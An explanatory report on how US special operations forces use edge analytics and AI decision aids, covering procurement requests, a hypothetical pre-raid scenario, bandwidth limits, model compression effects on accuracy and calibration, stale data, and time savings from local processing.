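# Edge analytics and AI decision aids for special operations forces: benefits, failures and oversight

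## Special operations teams and the decisions that field software informs

Special operations forces (SOF) are small, specially selected military units for missions such as raids, reconnaissance, hostage rescue and work with partner forces. Their teams often operate far from headquarters, with weak communications or none, and their commands want software that can process sensor data and offer advice where the team is. Edge analytics means analysing data on or near the device that collected it, rather than at a central facility. A decision aid is software that informs or recommends a decision that a person then makes. For example, software on one tablet may pick out vehicles in a drone's video (analytics) and then rank three routes by the risk of meeting them (a decision aid). Some more ambitious tools also estimate what an adversary will do next.

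US Special Operations Command (SOCOM) is the best documented buyer of such tools. It organises, equips and oversees American special operations forces, and it publishes many of its requests to industry.

### Small teams on a thin link

*What would special operations forces do in a really big war?* (White, 2026) puts the Army's share of American special operations forces at 22,000 soldiers, about a tenth of the Army. By comparison, the 2nd Infantry Division in Korea has 17,000. The Army's special operations units include the light infantry of the 75th Ranger Regiment, a helicopter regiment, battalions for psychological operations and civil affairs, and seven Special Forces groups, which send out teams of 12 to work with friendly local forces.

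A twelve-person special operations team has only what it can carry, while a division brings its own artillery, intelligence staff and signals troops to keep its links running. The team depends on others for heavy fire, a way out and most analysis, and usually has to reach them by radio. It also collects information for others. Brig. Gen. Joseph Wortham, who oversees the Army's Special Forces teams, told a conference in October 2026 that his soldiers are "one of those sensors out there" for the larger force, as White reported.

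The radio link is often the weakest part of this arrangement. In a February 2026 notice to industry, USSOCOM (2026) said it expected future missions to take place under constant threat of surveillance and in areas where communications are poor or impossible. Using the link is also risky. *The Hyper-Enabled Operator*, by MacCalman, Grubb and colleagues, points out that adversaries can detect, track and target networked equipment.

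The tactical edge is the military term for places where troops meet the adversary or the population, usually with little power, computing or connectivity. The older way to make up for a team's shortage of staff is reachback, the use of analysts, computers and data at a distant headquarters. Reachback gives the team specialist help for as long as the communications link holds. Edge analytics moves part of the specialists' work onto devices the team carries, so the specialists no longer do some of the checking they once did.

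### Advice and weapons

*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) traces decision support systems back to the 1970s, when they relied on intricate decision trees. Developers now train much of this software on data instead. A person using a decision aid still decides whether to fire, whereas an autonomous weapon, which has its own approval rules in the United States, selects and engages targets without human input at that moment.

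That distinction is harder to maintain when the software recommends a strike. Wood and colleagues discuss Lavender, an Israeli military system known to outsiders mainly through reporters' interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts. By those accounts, it combines calling patterns, message metadata, social media connections and frequent changes of residence into a risk score for each person, and flags those with the highest scores for possible lethal action. An officer who approves the top name has formally made a decision, but how much of the judgment was his own depends on what else he knew, how the screen presented the name and how long he had to look. Wood and colleagues argue that such systems let people offload the morally heavy choice of whom to attack, even when a human has the final say.

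Software that only processes intelligence can make exactly the same mistake as software that nominates targets. The difference is how much depends on the output, but a wrong label on a map can also kill people if a commander later uses the map to plan a strike.

Some weapons also blur the line between decision aids and autonomous weapons. For example, some Ukrainian firms sell modules that let a drone finish attacking a human-chosen target after jamming has cut the link to its pilot. For a team using such software, the product's label therefore matters less than whether the software describes, ranks or recommends, and whether the operator (a member of a special operations team in the field) has any independent way to check it.

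### A compound before a raid

Suppose a 12-person team has spent the night on a hillside 400 metres from a walled compound. An informant has told headquarters that a bomb maker sleeps there. The team has a long-lens camera, a small drone, a receiver that picks up nearby phones and handheld radios, and a tablet. The team's satellite link works for a few minutes at a time. Any raid has to start before dawn.

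Before a raid, the team must confirm that it has the right building. The informant's description must fit that compound and none of its neighbours, and everyone on the raid must mean the same building when they name it. Software can help with both by comparing current images with older ones and by laying a numbered grid over the streets. SOCOM has asked for the gridding software, and GCN's *Automated analytics for the tactical edge* described a test scenario in which developers build an app that automatically produces a gridded graphic of a neighbourhood before a raid on a building.

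The team also needs to know who is inside. SOCOM wants tools that identify people as well as count them. Biometric Update's *US special operations expands push for battlefield identity intelligence* reported a request for systems that recognise faces at up to 100 metres in varying light, match voices despite background noise, and compare DNA with local and reachback databases to help operators decide whether to hold or release someone. The team on the hillside is four times that far away, so it could not rely on face recognition to name anyone even if the system met its specification. It might get shapes, movements and a count of people who have crossed the yard, but that count would miss anyone who stayed indoors all night.

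A team approaching a compound has to judge whether the people inside will fight or flee. Unlike the occupants' identity, their reaction is not yet settled, and it depends partly on what the team does. Men who would sleep through a quiet approach on foot may shoot at a helicopter. Intent prediction is the attempt to estimate an adversary's goals and next actions from observed behaviour and prior knowledge. The same behaviour can fit different explanations, so two men taking turns at the gate could be guards on a rota or members of a family with a sick animal in the yard.

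The last decision is whether to go or abort. It depends on how serious each possible error would be, as well as on the estimated odds. A 70 per cent chance that the bomb-maker is inside might justify the raid if he is about to leave with a finished device, but might not if he is staying there all month. The team leader or a distant commander decides, depending on their orders. A tablet could show that person the evidence for each answer, or only the word "go", which would save time but hide how the software weighed the evidence and the possible errors.

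A mistake in one decision on the list also affects the decisions after it. If the team has picked the wrong house, even a sound forecast of how the bomb-maker's guards will react is useless.

### From analysts in Iraq to requests for agents

American special operations forces learned to base raids on data well before they had AI. The usual example is Task Force 714, which fought al-Qaeda in Iraq. Richard Shultz and Gen. Richard Clarke, then SOCOM's commander, told its history in an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point. The task force carried out 18 raids across Iraq in August 2004 and 300 in August 2006.

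The task force increased its raids sixteenfold through a targeting cycle called F3EAD: find, fix, finish, exploit, analyse, disseminate. Raiders brought back documents, phones and hard drives. In the exploit phase, analysts and operators immediately searched this material for a new target that the force could hit right away. In the analyse phase, analysts studied the same material more slowly to understand the network behind it. Software helped them search and connect records that had been kept in separate collections. The increase in raids doesn't show how many went to the right house, and it can't be used to measure the software's effect because the task force also brought many more analysts to Iraq and persuaded intelligence agencies to share what they had.

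The model did not carry over well to the 2010s. Small American teams worked from remote bases, without a large army around them, and relied on video from drones. Most of the analysts who watched that video were in the United States, and they could not keep up with the volume, which one estimate put at 327,000 hours in 2011. In Baghdad in 2016, Frank Kendall, then a senior Pentagon official, asked who was analysing the video from the smaller drones and was told that no one was.

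Project Maven, which the Pentagon set up in 2017 to automate this work, gave its first tools to special operations units. Early on, only about half of the detections were accurate, according to the Modern War Institute essay, and the software had trouble telling men, women and children apart, which is much of what the team on the hillside needs to know. Operators criticised the mistakes bluntly but still saw potential. They asked for alerts about activity near a target site and help building a picture of daily routines there. Shultz and Clarke report great improvement since, but they rely on assessments by SOF leaders and give no later accuracy figure. One of the two also ran the command that was promoting the tools.

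Around 2019 SOCOM named the wider ambition the "hyper-enabled operator". MacCalman and colleagues defined this as a SOF professional whose equipment increases situational awareness, reduces cognitive load and speeds up decisions at the edge. They used "operator" broadly, to include helicopter door gunners and civil affairs specialists. They based the idea on American strategist John Boyd's OODA loop, in which each side observes, orients itself, decides and acts, and the side that completes the loop faster with better actions gains the advantage. The aim was to reduce the time for the first three steps towards zero. Teams in hostile territory cannot rely on computers far to the rear, so they have to take some of their computing with them.

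The paper argues that SOF should accept some loss of accuracy in return for speed, and should act in anticipation of an adversary instead of waiting to observe. In the compound example, a team doing this might go in before anyone has confirmed that the man at the gate is a guard. The paper also says that experiments would have to establish whether the proposed tools, such as fused sensors and live translation, speed up decisions at all.

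SOCOM's 2020 request was more practical. SOCOM wanted the information it was already getting, but without depending on analysts "outside the tactical bubble", in words quoted by GCN. The gridded map was one of three test scenarios, and the only one that concerned a raid. In another, a team had to learn quickly about the social, cultural, economic and political sensitivities of a contested area, using a Tactical Assault Kit, the map-based software that many operators carry, with no connection to the cloud. The third called for an app that provided similar information about a key local leader. The request as a whole focused on the period before a conflict, when mishandling a conversation may do more damage than missing a target.

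By mid-2025 SOCOM had added agentic AI to a standing request for research, according to DefenseScoop's *SOCOM adds new advanced AI capabilities to tech wish list*. The term covers software that plans and carries out a series of steps towards a goal with limited human direction. The same list included target recognition that refines itself on devices in the field, and models that retrain autonomously. In December 2025 SOCOM issued a separate request for agents and invited developers to demonstrate them at a Florida range the following April. MeriTalk reported that the command wanted agents that "can collaborate to perform tactical or operational tasks" and that fit into software it already owned, along with small, low-power computers to run them and tools to measure their accuracy.

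USSOCOM's February 2026 notice covers more subjects but contains much less about agents. It lists twelve areas of interest, from body armour to seabed warfare, and stays open for two years. Its one line on agents proposes putting them in communications headsets to reduce the operator's mental load. USSOCOM also asks for processing that continues when a team is disconnected and for data collection fast enough to support "predictive analysis". All these documents record what USSOCOM hoped to buy, so they are poor evidence of what a team carries.

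### Use and disagreement in 2026

At SOF Week, the special operations community's annual conference in Tampa, in May 2026, a SOCOM programme manager said units were already using generative AI "heavily" for resource allocation and force deployment, and were "delving" into its use for tactical operations (Defense One, *Smaller, easier, smarter*, 2026). Most of the tools ran in the cloud, which a disconnected team cannot reach, so the command was looking for smaller language models, ways to put cloud-style computing nearer the team, and voice control.

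Shephard Media's *How US Special Operations Forces are using AI to transform modern warfare* (2026) described more advanced use, with SOCOM already deploying AI tools and autonomous systems at the tactical edge. The two accounts can both be right, because generative AI is only one kind of AI and a drone can recognise vehicles without it. Together they suggest that teams had some AI in the field in 2026, but that language-model tools, which can read a report or propose a plan, still mostly needed a network connection.

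Later developments have changed little for the team on the hillside. In October 2026, SOCOM agreed to pay up to $7.5 million for a prototype of Omega, planning software from the start-up Smack Technologies. The company's chief executive said in *Smack Technologies lands new deal for AI prototype* (2026) that Omega's small models can run on local machines, keep working when communications drop and send data when a connection returns. That is close to what SOCOM has wanted since 2020, but the description comes from the seller, and Omega is for commanders who plan campaigns. A month later, MeriTalk's *SOCOM Seeks Commercial AI Platform to Unify Acquisition Workflows* reported that the command was looking for a cloud platform to handle procurement paperwork, with humans still making the decisions.

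SOCOM's leaders gave different accounts in Tampa of what AI is for. The Associated Press quoted Adm. Frank Bradley, the command's commander, as saying that troops "have to be very careful" about how they bring AI into the use of lethal force. But he could see a future in which AI determines which targets to hit, provided that humans are confident it will "deliver violence only where we intend it to be delivered". Sgt. Maj. Andrew Krogman, the command's senior enlisted leader, saw AI taking over administrative tasks so that operators could concentrate on the mission. Melissa Johnson, its head of acquisition, said AI was meant to enhance operators' judgment, not to replace it.

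When AP asked about Bradley's remarks, an unnamed Pentagon official instead emphasized tools that help troops identify targets more quickly and so speed up strikes. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, made a similar point in the Department of War's *Senior DOW Tech Official Says Department AI Use Up 1,775%* (2026), saying he wanted AI in combat troops' systems to make them faster, more precise and "as lethal as possible".

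Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told AP that both descriptions of military AI are true. This is a fair account of current use. Her centre had studied an Army corps that used AI to target artillery as efficiently as the best unit in recent American history, with 2,000 fewer people. Other offices use AI for office work. Some uses fit both descriptions. During the Iran war, Air Force special operations troops used AI "bots" to convert top secret intelligence to the lower secret level within seconds, so that they could share it with drone operators. The task is clerical, but the software could drop a detail that a drone operator needs.

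The officials differ mainly over how to use the minutes that software saves. A tool that writes the team's reports gives its leader more time to watch the compound, but one meant to shorten the time between sighting and strike leaves less, unless somebody decides to use the time saved for a second look. The hyper-enabled operator paper favored speed. Bradley's condition favors more caution, although in the remarks that AP quoted he named no error rate or test that would give him the confidence he asked for.

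## How sensor data are processed in the field

### From a camera to a mark on the map

A small drone above a compound takes about 30 pictures a second, but the team leader wants a single line, such as "two people crossed the yard at 02:10, heading for the east gate". Several programs run in sequence to produce that line, and each discards data that the later ones cannot recover.

Makers of military systems publish little about these programs, but some civilian drones use similar ones. *Moving Like a Human* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2026) describes software that lets a drone follow one person. The software is designed for a Raspberry Pi Zero 2W, a hobbyist's computer with half a gigabyte of memory. At a usual following distance, a person appears only 10 to 60 pixels tall, too small to tell from a rock by appearance alone, so the software relies on movement.

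The software starts by working out how the drone has moved. It follows up to 120 corner points from one picture to the next, shifts the earlier picture to line up with the later one, and subtracts. Anything still bright in the result has probably moved by itself. In the detection step, a neural network with about 22,000 parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) marks where a person is likely to be. The tracker then joins the marks from successive pictures into a path. It predicts the person's next position from their last position and speed, and corrects the prediction when a new detection arrives. The tracker found its target again in 93.6 per cent of 783 trials in which the researchers hid the person from view. Every eighth picture, another small network checks whether the tracked object moves like a walking human, because swaying branches also move between pictures.

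In 4,200 pictures with nobody in them, the detector falsely detected about one person for every three pictures, and the movement check halved that rate. When Jafari and colleagues let the software choose its own target in empty footage, it locked on to something about 720 times an hour. They treat this as a stress test, because in normal use the drone's owner points out the person to follow. Alerting a team whenever anyone enters a yard is closer to the stress test, because the software has to find the person itself.

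Fusion means combining the drone's results with those of the team's long-lens camera and radio receiver. The software puts every report on the same clock and map grid, then works out which reports concern the same object. If the receiver places a handheld radio within 50 metres of the gate and the camera shows a man at the gate, the software may merge the two into one entry, "man with radio", but the radio could belong to someone else indoors. Agreement between two cameras is weaker evidence when the same model analyses both feeds, since it can make the same mistake on each.

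Staff have often processed sensor data by hand. *Network Architecture in Support of Data Strategy for Naval Special Warfare* (Jennings, 2021), a master's thesis by a US Navy officer, describes planning teams that fused information manually. The result therefore depended on the team's experience and the quality of the information it received.

The operator gets the result as a symbol on a map, a picture or a spoken alert. The Android version of the Tactical Assault Kit can also show live video and teammates' positions, according to Jennings. Speech leaves the operator's eyes free, but a short alert can't easily convey a location, an image and a degree of uncertainty. The device stores the raw data and its results, and sends some of this material on when it regains a connection.

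### What fits through the link

Suppose a drone's video takes up 5 megabits a second. An hour of it comes to 2.25 gigabytes, which takes about 19.5 hours to send over a link that carries 256 kilobits a second. If the drone's software sends only a 200-byte record of each detection, with its time, place, type and confidence score, then 2,000 detections come to 400 kilobytes and take 12.5 seconds to send.

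At that speed, a three-minute satellite connection could carry about nine seconds of the video, or all 2,000 detections with plenty of time to spare.

Many links are faster than this. Jennings reports that typical satellite rates in 2021 were about 40 megabits a second at a naval special warfare headquarters and 5 at the forward element, and that some radios could send up to 16 megabits a second to others in line of sight. Even so, a single video stream at the rate in this example would fill the forward element's satellite connection, leaving no capacity for voice, chat or a second drone.

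A detection record describes only what the model found. An analyst at headquarters who receives 2,000 of them cannot tell that the model missed a man or labelled a shovel a "rifle". A queue and a quarrel at the gate may both arrive as six entries marked "person". The records are also of little use to engineers, who need the images the model got wrong in order to correct it.

The team can send some pictures as a compromise. Sending a 20-kilobyte picture of each detection would raise the total to 40 megabytes and the time to 21 minutes. Sending pictures of only the 50 most doubtful detections would take about half a minute, but this works only if the model's confidence scores reliably identify the doubtful ones.

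Storage is much less of a constraint. A 128-gigabyte card holds about 57 hours of this video, so the full record can stay on the device until the team returns. The team loses that record if the device doesn't come back, and an adversary who captures the device gets the video.

### Sharing the work between drone, vehicle and cloud

A drone or a tablet can detect and track objects and draw a map, but heat and a small battery limit how much computing it can do. A vehicle, boat or temporary base can carry a node, a rugged server with its own power supply. Nodes can combine the output of several drones and run larger models. Training a new model or searching years of archived video usually needs a distant data centre (the cloud).

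Nodes vary widely in size. *Tactical ISR/C2 Integration with AI/ML Augmentation* (Maule, 2022) describes one tested for the US Navy that had 112 processor cores and 122 terabytes of storage in a single chassis. ExecutiveBiz's *Anduril Selected as AWS Preferred Edge Provider for Defense* (2026) describes a larger system, a data centre in a transportable shelter, sold by the defence company Anduril and the cloud company Amazon Web Services (AWS). The sellers say that two people without special training can set it up in under ten minutes and that a helicopter can carry it slung underneath. A twelve-person team on foot could use such a data centre only by radio.

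SOCOM officials in Tampa wanted to spread work across these layers when they asked for cloud-style computing nearer to the team. Some people call this idea "fog computing", according to Defense One. The drone might detect a truck within a fraction of a second. A node in a vehicle could compare it with the trucks other drones recorded in the past hour, and the cloud could search six months of video for it overnight. If the cloud link fails, the archive search has to wait. If the link to the vehicle also fails, the team still has the drone's own detections.

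Each layer must be able to run without the one above it, but some products sold for the edge cannot. Maule compared two Microsoft products. One could run offline but required five servers, and the chassis he was testing held four. The other could run on two servers but at the time had to stay connected to Microsoft's public cloud, so he stopped testing it and used different software.

### The Special Operations Command Pacific project

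Bala Selvam, an entrepreneur and former Marine, became chief technical officer of Special Operations Command Pacific in early 2025. He found that people with fast networks and ample computing power had designed most of the military's data systems and had little reason to care how far the data travelled. Defense One's *How a former Marine is rewriting the future of battlefield AI* reported his account in July 2026, after he spoke at an AWS conference alongside Joshua Hobgood, who leads AWS's sales of AI services to militaries worldwide.

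Selvam said the headquarters in Hawaii was 9,000 miles from its second-largest data centre, too far to transfer data efficiently even with low-orbit satellites. Analysis and bureaucracy could add thousands more miles before the data reached the troops. He said SOCOM's data "goes back to Tampa" and the other services' data goes to Washington. These detours slowed operators who wanted to combine top secret and public information, analyse it, send it to troops and share it with partners.

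Distance can explain only part of the delay. Light in an optical fibre covers 9,000 miles in less than a tenth of a second, so a short message should arrive quickly unless something else holds it up, such as a crowded link, a security check or an approval. Defense One describes the race with China as a matter of milliseconds and puts China's speed at 83 per cent of America's, but it does not specify what was timed. A closer computer would shorten the network delay but would not speed up approvals.

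Selvam most wanted to solve the problem of "cross-domain" transfer, the movement of data between networks with different classification levels. AWS, describing its own trial with drone tracking data, also calls this a persistent challenge in military communications.

He first asked senior leaders to write down everything they expected people to do. He expected hundreds of items and got about ten. He then went down the chains of command asking what each office used and how, and found many commanders buying software that did not match their tasks. To make them define those tasks, he took away everyone's computers, hung up whiteboards and had staff walk to the operations centre to deliver their contributions. When someone said which tool they missed, he gave back a computer with only that tool on it, perhaps software for a spreadsheet and a slide. He restored products from the data companies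 Palantir and Databricks only when people wanted to work faster. He says he almost lost his job over it, but the command gained a written record of how its people worked.

Around January 2026 Selvam visited AWS's offices in Virginia and told Hobgood that he wanted to "solve for AI at the edge". In two hours they sketched a plan for smaller cloud computing nodes, which would use less power and, they hoped, be harder to target. Hobgood said each would support a battalion, replacing larger nodes meant for divisions of 20,000 or more. He described a battalion as "a few thousand troops", which is closer to a brigade, and the article later calls the clusters brigade-sized. Either way, each node is planned for a unit hundreds of times larger than a twelve-person team, and the team would still need a working link to reach it.

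The plan also divides tasks between people and AI agents. Hobgood said commanders would state the division when they assigned work, for example by giving humans six of ten tasks and telling them how agents would take over the other four. He did not say which four, and the count alone does not show how much human judgment remains, because filing reports is very different from ranking compounds for a raid.

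Hobgood said that he and Selvam designed the system on the assumption that "up to the point of a conflict scenario, there will be connectivity". Agents and other tools at the edge would send data back to the cloud so that the system could keep learning. Most of the inference (running a trained model on new data) would take place in AWS's cloud, which would earn AWS money. Over the following months, the two men came to think that smaller models could give troops useful results while using little power, and the plan moved towards local processing. The Defense One article does not mention any trial without a connection.

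The assumption that a system can reach the cloud until war begins is reasonable for a garrison in peacetime but riskier for special operations teams, which often work beyond reliable links before any declared conflict. Losing the link at the start of a war would also stop new examples from reaching the cloud just when they would be most useful. The system would have learned from peacetime data, and an adversary who starts fighting is likely to change his vehicles, routes and radio habits. Researchers use the term distribution shift for this kind of difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it processes in use.

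### Making a model fit

Small devices can run only models that fit in their memory. A model with 8 billion parameters needs about 16 gigabytes at 16 bits (two bytes) per parameter, or 4 gigabytes at 4 bits. In practice, 4-bit models need somewhat more, because some parts usually stay at higher precision. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested a 4-bit model with 7.6 billion parameters that took up about 4.8 gigabytes, compared with a calculated 3.8.

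Quantisation stores each parameter with fewer bits. Sixteen bits can represent 65,536 values and four bits only 16, so going from sixteen bits to four means rounding each parameter to the nearest of 16 levels, usually with a separate scale for each small group of parameters. Pruning removes the parameters, or whole layers, that contribute least to the output. Distillation trains a small model to reproduce the answers of a large one. Engineers can combine these methods, for example by distilling a model and then quantising the result.

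Quantisation can fail without any error message. Many methods round the values that pass through the network as well as its parameters, so engineers run sample data through the model to find the range of those values. When Jafari and colleagues estimated the range with a running average, it smoothed away the rare large values that the network used to size its bounding boxes, and the detector's accuracy score fell from 0.694 to 0.361. Using the minimum and maximum instead brought the score to within 0.008 of the original model's.

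*Synthetic and Derived Training Images for Campus Waste Detection* (2026) reports that the 8-bit version of a litter detector was about a quarter of the original's size but ran more slowly and detected nothing. The researchers did not find the cause, and they warn against blaming quantisation in general. Someone looking at a tablet cannot tell this kind of failure from an empty yard, so the converted file has to be tested on the device itself.

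### Speed and power on small computers

Small computers can now detect objects in drone video. *LAF-YOLOv10 with Partial Convolution Backbone, Attention-Guided Feature Pyramid, Auxiliary P2 Head* (2026) tested a detector for drone images on two NVIDIA Jetson computers. It processed 24.3 images a second on the smaller one, with a peak draw of 11.4 watts, and 65.4 a second on the larger. At that peak draw, a 100-watt-hour battery would last nearly nine hours if it powered nothing else. Jafari and colleagues claim almost 32 images a second on their much weaker board, although their introduction lists measurement on the device as future work.

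*Seeing at the Edge* (2026) ran vision-language models, which can answer questions about images, on a Raspberry Pi 5 and a small Jetson. The devices drew about 6 to 9 watts and used 40 to 212 joules per query, which implies roughly 7 to 23 seconds per answer. An operator could therefore ask about some images, such as what is parked by the east wall, but not every image.

Language models that reason step by step are slower still. In *EdgeReasoning*, Kubwimana and Huang (2025) gave 150 multiple-choice questions to several models running on a Jetson AGX Orin. Both work for NVIDIA, which makes the Orin.

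| Model and size in parameters | Method | Correct | Time per question | Energy per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | Direct answer | 60.8% | 0.6 s | 26 J |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Direct answer | 58.3% | 2.5 s | 78 J |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 1.5 billion | Reasoning | 38.3% | 45 s | 404 J |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 8 billion | Reasoning | 61.7% | 143 s | 4,206 J |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 14 billion | Reasoning | 80.6% | 207 s | 2,599 J |

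The 8-billion-parameter reasoning model took more than two minutes per question and answered only one or two more correctly than a model that took less than a second. The 14-billion-parameter model was far more accurate, but a team with only minutes available could ask it very few questions. Newer small models may do better on the same hardware, since those in the table date from 2024 and early 2025.

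Quantising the reasoning models to 4 bits made them two to five times faster, and they lost between 0.6 and 6.2 per cent of their original accuracy. This trade-off is worthwhile on average, but not for every kind of model. *LoopQ* (2026) tested models that control robots on a newer Jetson and found that quantisation never lowered the energy used over a whole task. *A Measurement Study of LLM Inference Trade-offs Across Edge Continuum Hardware* (2026) compared models of similar size on a Jetson Orin and found that a smaller file did not reliably mean a faster or less accurate model. Buyers therefore need measurements of each model on the device that will run it.

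### Rare cases and confidence scores

A compressed model can keep nearly the same average score while changing many of its answers, because some right answers become wrong and some wrong ones become right. *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (2026) cites an earlier study in which quantisation switched 5 to 13.6 per cent of answers between right and wrong, although overall accuracy fell by less than 2 per cent. It matters to a special operations team which answers change, because a test set may consist mostly of ordinary trucks on roads, while a raid may depend on recognising an unusual vehicle under a tarpaulin.

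Research on image models suggests that compression may reduce accuracy most on rare cases. *Input-Layer Starvation* (2026) cites earlier studies in which pruned image classifiers kept their overall accuracy, but most of the loss fell on a small set of classes and unusual examples. It attributes most of the damage in its own experiments, on small network-intrusion detectors, to a pruning recipe that engineers can change. According to *Toward Multi-Domain and Long-Tailed Quantization via Feature Alignment and Scaling* (2026), quantisation probably harms rare classes because common classes set the range of values, leaving only a few levels to represent the rare ones.

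*Scaling Laws in the Tiny Regime* (2026) compared image models of different sizes. Accuracy on the five hardest classes was about 10 per cent in the smallest model and 53 per cent in the largest, while accuracy on the five easiest changed much less. The paper warns that a model shrunk to fit a tiny chip will lose accuracy on rare classes first, but it tested hard classes rather than rare ones, and rare objects can be easy to recognise.

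Other results are milder, or point the other way. *CropCop* (2026) quantised a plant-disease classifier, and its accuracy fell by 0.05 percentage points. An average that weighted every disease equally fell by 0.48 points, which would fit the idea that rare classes lose more, but both changes were small enough to be chance. Wu, Semenova and colleagues (2026), in *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, tested 11 compression methods on three language models. On one set of factual questions, the models lost a larger share of what they had known about famous subjects than about obscure ones. They still knew more about the famous subjects, and the pattern was less consistent on a second set.

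More worryingly, Wu and colleagues found that mild compression made 22 to 35 per cent of the models' correct answers wrong, at settings where the usual measures showed little damage. The models' confidence in these new errors was often about 40 to 60 per cent, so a user would have had little warning.

A model's confidence scores are well calibrated if, for example, about 70 per cent of the answers given with 70 per cent confidence are right. Expected calibration error measures the gap between confidence and accuracy, with zero being perfect. In *Bits or permutations?* (2026), a 0.6-billion-parameter model had an average confidence of 68 per cent but was right 49 per cent of the time. Quantising it to 4 bits raised its calibration error from 0.182 to 0.332. The error of a 1.7-billion-parameter model rose from 0.240 to 0.284.

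Quantisation may affect larger models less. *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (2025) found only small changes in average confidence for most of its models, though confidence fell by 10 to 13 per cent for a few combinations of model and task. But a stable average can mislead. *Target-Aware Calibration Data Selection for Preserving Uncertainty in Quantized Language Models* (2026) reports that, on one set of questions, quantised models often became less confident when right while staying highly confident when wrong. This pattern is especially bad for a team that sends headquarters only its 50 most doubtful detections, because the confident mistakes would stay on the drone.

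Calibration error is an imperfect measure. Its value depends on how researchers group the scores (*Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, 2026), and it improved in some of the models that Wu and colleagues damaged most, because accuracy and confidence had both fallen to nearly zero. *Bits or permutations?* suggests repeating a multiple-choice question with the options in a different order each time. Disagreement among the answers was a better warning than a single confidence score, but each repetition takes time and battery power.

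These studies provide fairly strong evidence that confidence scores in very small language models get worse when the models are compressed to 4 bits. The evidence that compression harms recognition of rare objects more than common ones is weaker and depends on the method. The tests used quiz questions, plant photographs and everyday images, so they can't show how compression would affect a detector used to find rifles at night.

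### Stale data and diverging models

A disconnected tablet keeps working from the data it last downloaded, and its screen may not show that those data are out of date. Its map may include a bridge that has since collapsed. If headquarters takes a man off a watchlist on Tuesday, a team that last connected on Monday will still get an alert when it photographs him. The alert is wrong even though the software matched his face correctly, because the tablet still has the old watchlist.

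How far behind a team falls depends partly on the size of the update. A few changed names on a watchlist would take seconds to send over a 256-kilobit-per-second link. *Efficient Edge Deployment of Quantized YOLOv4-Tiny for Aerial Emergency Object Detection* (2025) shrank a detector from 22.5 to 6.4 megabytes, and the smaller version would take a little over three minutes. The 4-gigabyte language model would take almost 35 hours. A team that connects for a few minutes at a time could keep its watchlist fairly current and perhaps replace a small detector, but it would have to use the language model it left base with.

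Teams that leave at different times may carry different versions of the detection software. If one team's detector reports a person at 60 per cent confidence and another's at 50, the second team's map will tend to show more people on the same street. A commander who compares the two maps could mistake the difference in settings for a difference in the number of people present.

Models that retrain themselves in the field, which SOCOM has asked for, would drift further apart. Justin Neroda of the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton told Janes, in an interview from 2024 or earlier, that the systems then entering service could run models at the edge but did almost no training there. He expected training at the edge to increase, and said the difficulty was sending what a device had learned back to a central computer without sending all the data. Sending the changed parameters instead does not always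 help, because a full set for an 8-billion-parameter model at 16 bits would take nearly six days over the same link. Headquarters would also have to decide how to merge a model adapted to one valley with one adapted to another.

Records made offline can conflict when devices reconnect. Suppose one team marks a building as empty at 01:00 and another records two armed men entering it at 01:40, while both are offline. If the second team reconnects first and the system keeps whichever entry arrives last, it will list the building as empty. Sorting by time helps only if the devices' clocks agree, and they can drift when jamming blocks the satellite time signal. The system may also count one truck as two if both teams photograph it.

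One remedy is to log every event, so that new entries do not erase old ones. The software in Maule's design does this with streams of events that users can record and replay. Its nodes operate offline and synchronise when communications return. Anduril and AWS say their systems keep imagery available across sites when the network is degraded, according to ExecutiveBiz. Neither account includes data on how often records conflict or how old they are when someone relies on them.

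Developers could attach a time, a model version and an expiry date to each item, so that a watchlist alert appeared with the words "list six days old". The operator would then have reason to be careful, but would still not know whether a building was empty. Someone would have to check the original pictures, which might still be on a drone in another team's pack.

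## What local processing changes for an operator's decisions

### Forty minutes or fourteen

Commands hope that analysing data beside the team will save time. Suppose the team on the hillside flies its drone over the compound to see whether anyone is guarding the east gate. It can send the video to headquarters and wait for an answer, or analyse it on a computer in someone's pack.

| Step | Analysis at headquarters | Analysis with the team |
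|---|---|---|
| Collect the video | 5 min | 5 min |
| Transmit it | 10 min | 0 min |
| Queue and analyse | 15 min | 1 min |
| Return the answer | 2 min | 0 min |
| Decide | 8 min | 8 min |
| Total | 40 min | 14 min |

Local processing saves 26 minutes, 14 from the software and 12 from the computer's location. If headquarters ran the same software as soon as the video arrived, the analysis would take one minute instead of 15, and the whole sequence would take 26 minutes. A command whose main problem is a backlog of unwatched video could therefore get more than half the benefit without giving the team a computer, provided the link held.

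With local processing, the human decision takes up 8 of the 14 minutes. The software takes one minute, so doubling its speed would save only another 30 seconds. To decide within ten minutes, the team would have to shorten the drone's flight or the deliberation. The team could also use the time it has saved to fly more passes with the drone. Each pass would take six minutes, including the analysis, so the team could fly four more and still decide after 38 minutes.

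### Other claimed benefits

Marine special operations officers want to shorten the delay for distant commanders as well as for teams. Lt. Col. Matthew Deffenbaugh told a conference in Washington that somebody has to combine the data from the field into a picture before a decision-maker can authorise a strike (Ferran, *Marines special ops focus on data at the edge*, 2025). He wanted to do as much of this as possible at the lowest level and send back smaller packages of data. His approach relies on people as well as software, and the Marines are short of the right people. At a May 2026 hearing, a senator said the Marine command had filled 2,802 of its 3,337 positions (Senate Armed Services Committee, *To Receive Testimony on the United States Special Operations Command*, 2026). Its commander, Maj. Gen. Peter Huntley, said that most of the missing Marines were specialists, mainly in intelligence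 and communications.

A local computer also keeps working when the link fails. In *Statement for the Record*, Conley (2026), the head of Air Force Special Operations Command, described an unexpected communications outage during combat operations. Staff in Florida found other routes and restored the links across the theatre within hours. A team with local software could keep detecting vehicles during such an outage, but it could not request a helicopter or a commander's approval.

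Sending less by radio makes a team harder to find, because an adversary's direction-finding receivers have less time to take a bearing. For the same reason, the survival radio that American airmen carry sends simple messages in short bursts that are hard to intercept, then switches to a less stealthy radio when rescuers are close (Altman and Newdick, 2026, *Everything We Now Know About The Operation To Rescue The F-15E WSO*). On the slow link in the earlier example, a team that sent detection records instead of video would cut its transmission time from hours to seconds. The drone would still have to transmit to the tablet, and teammates who share a map would still have to transmit to each other.

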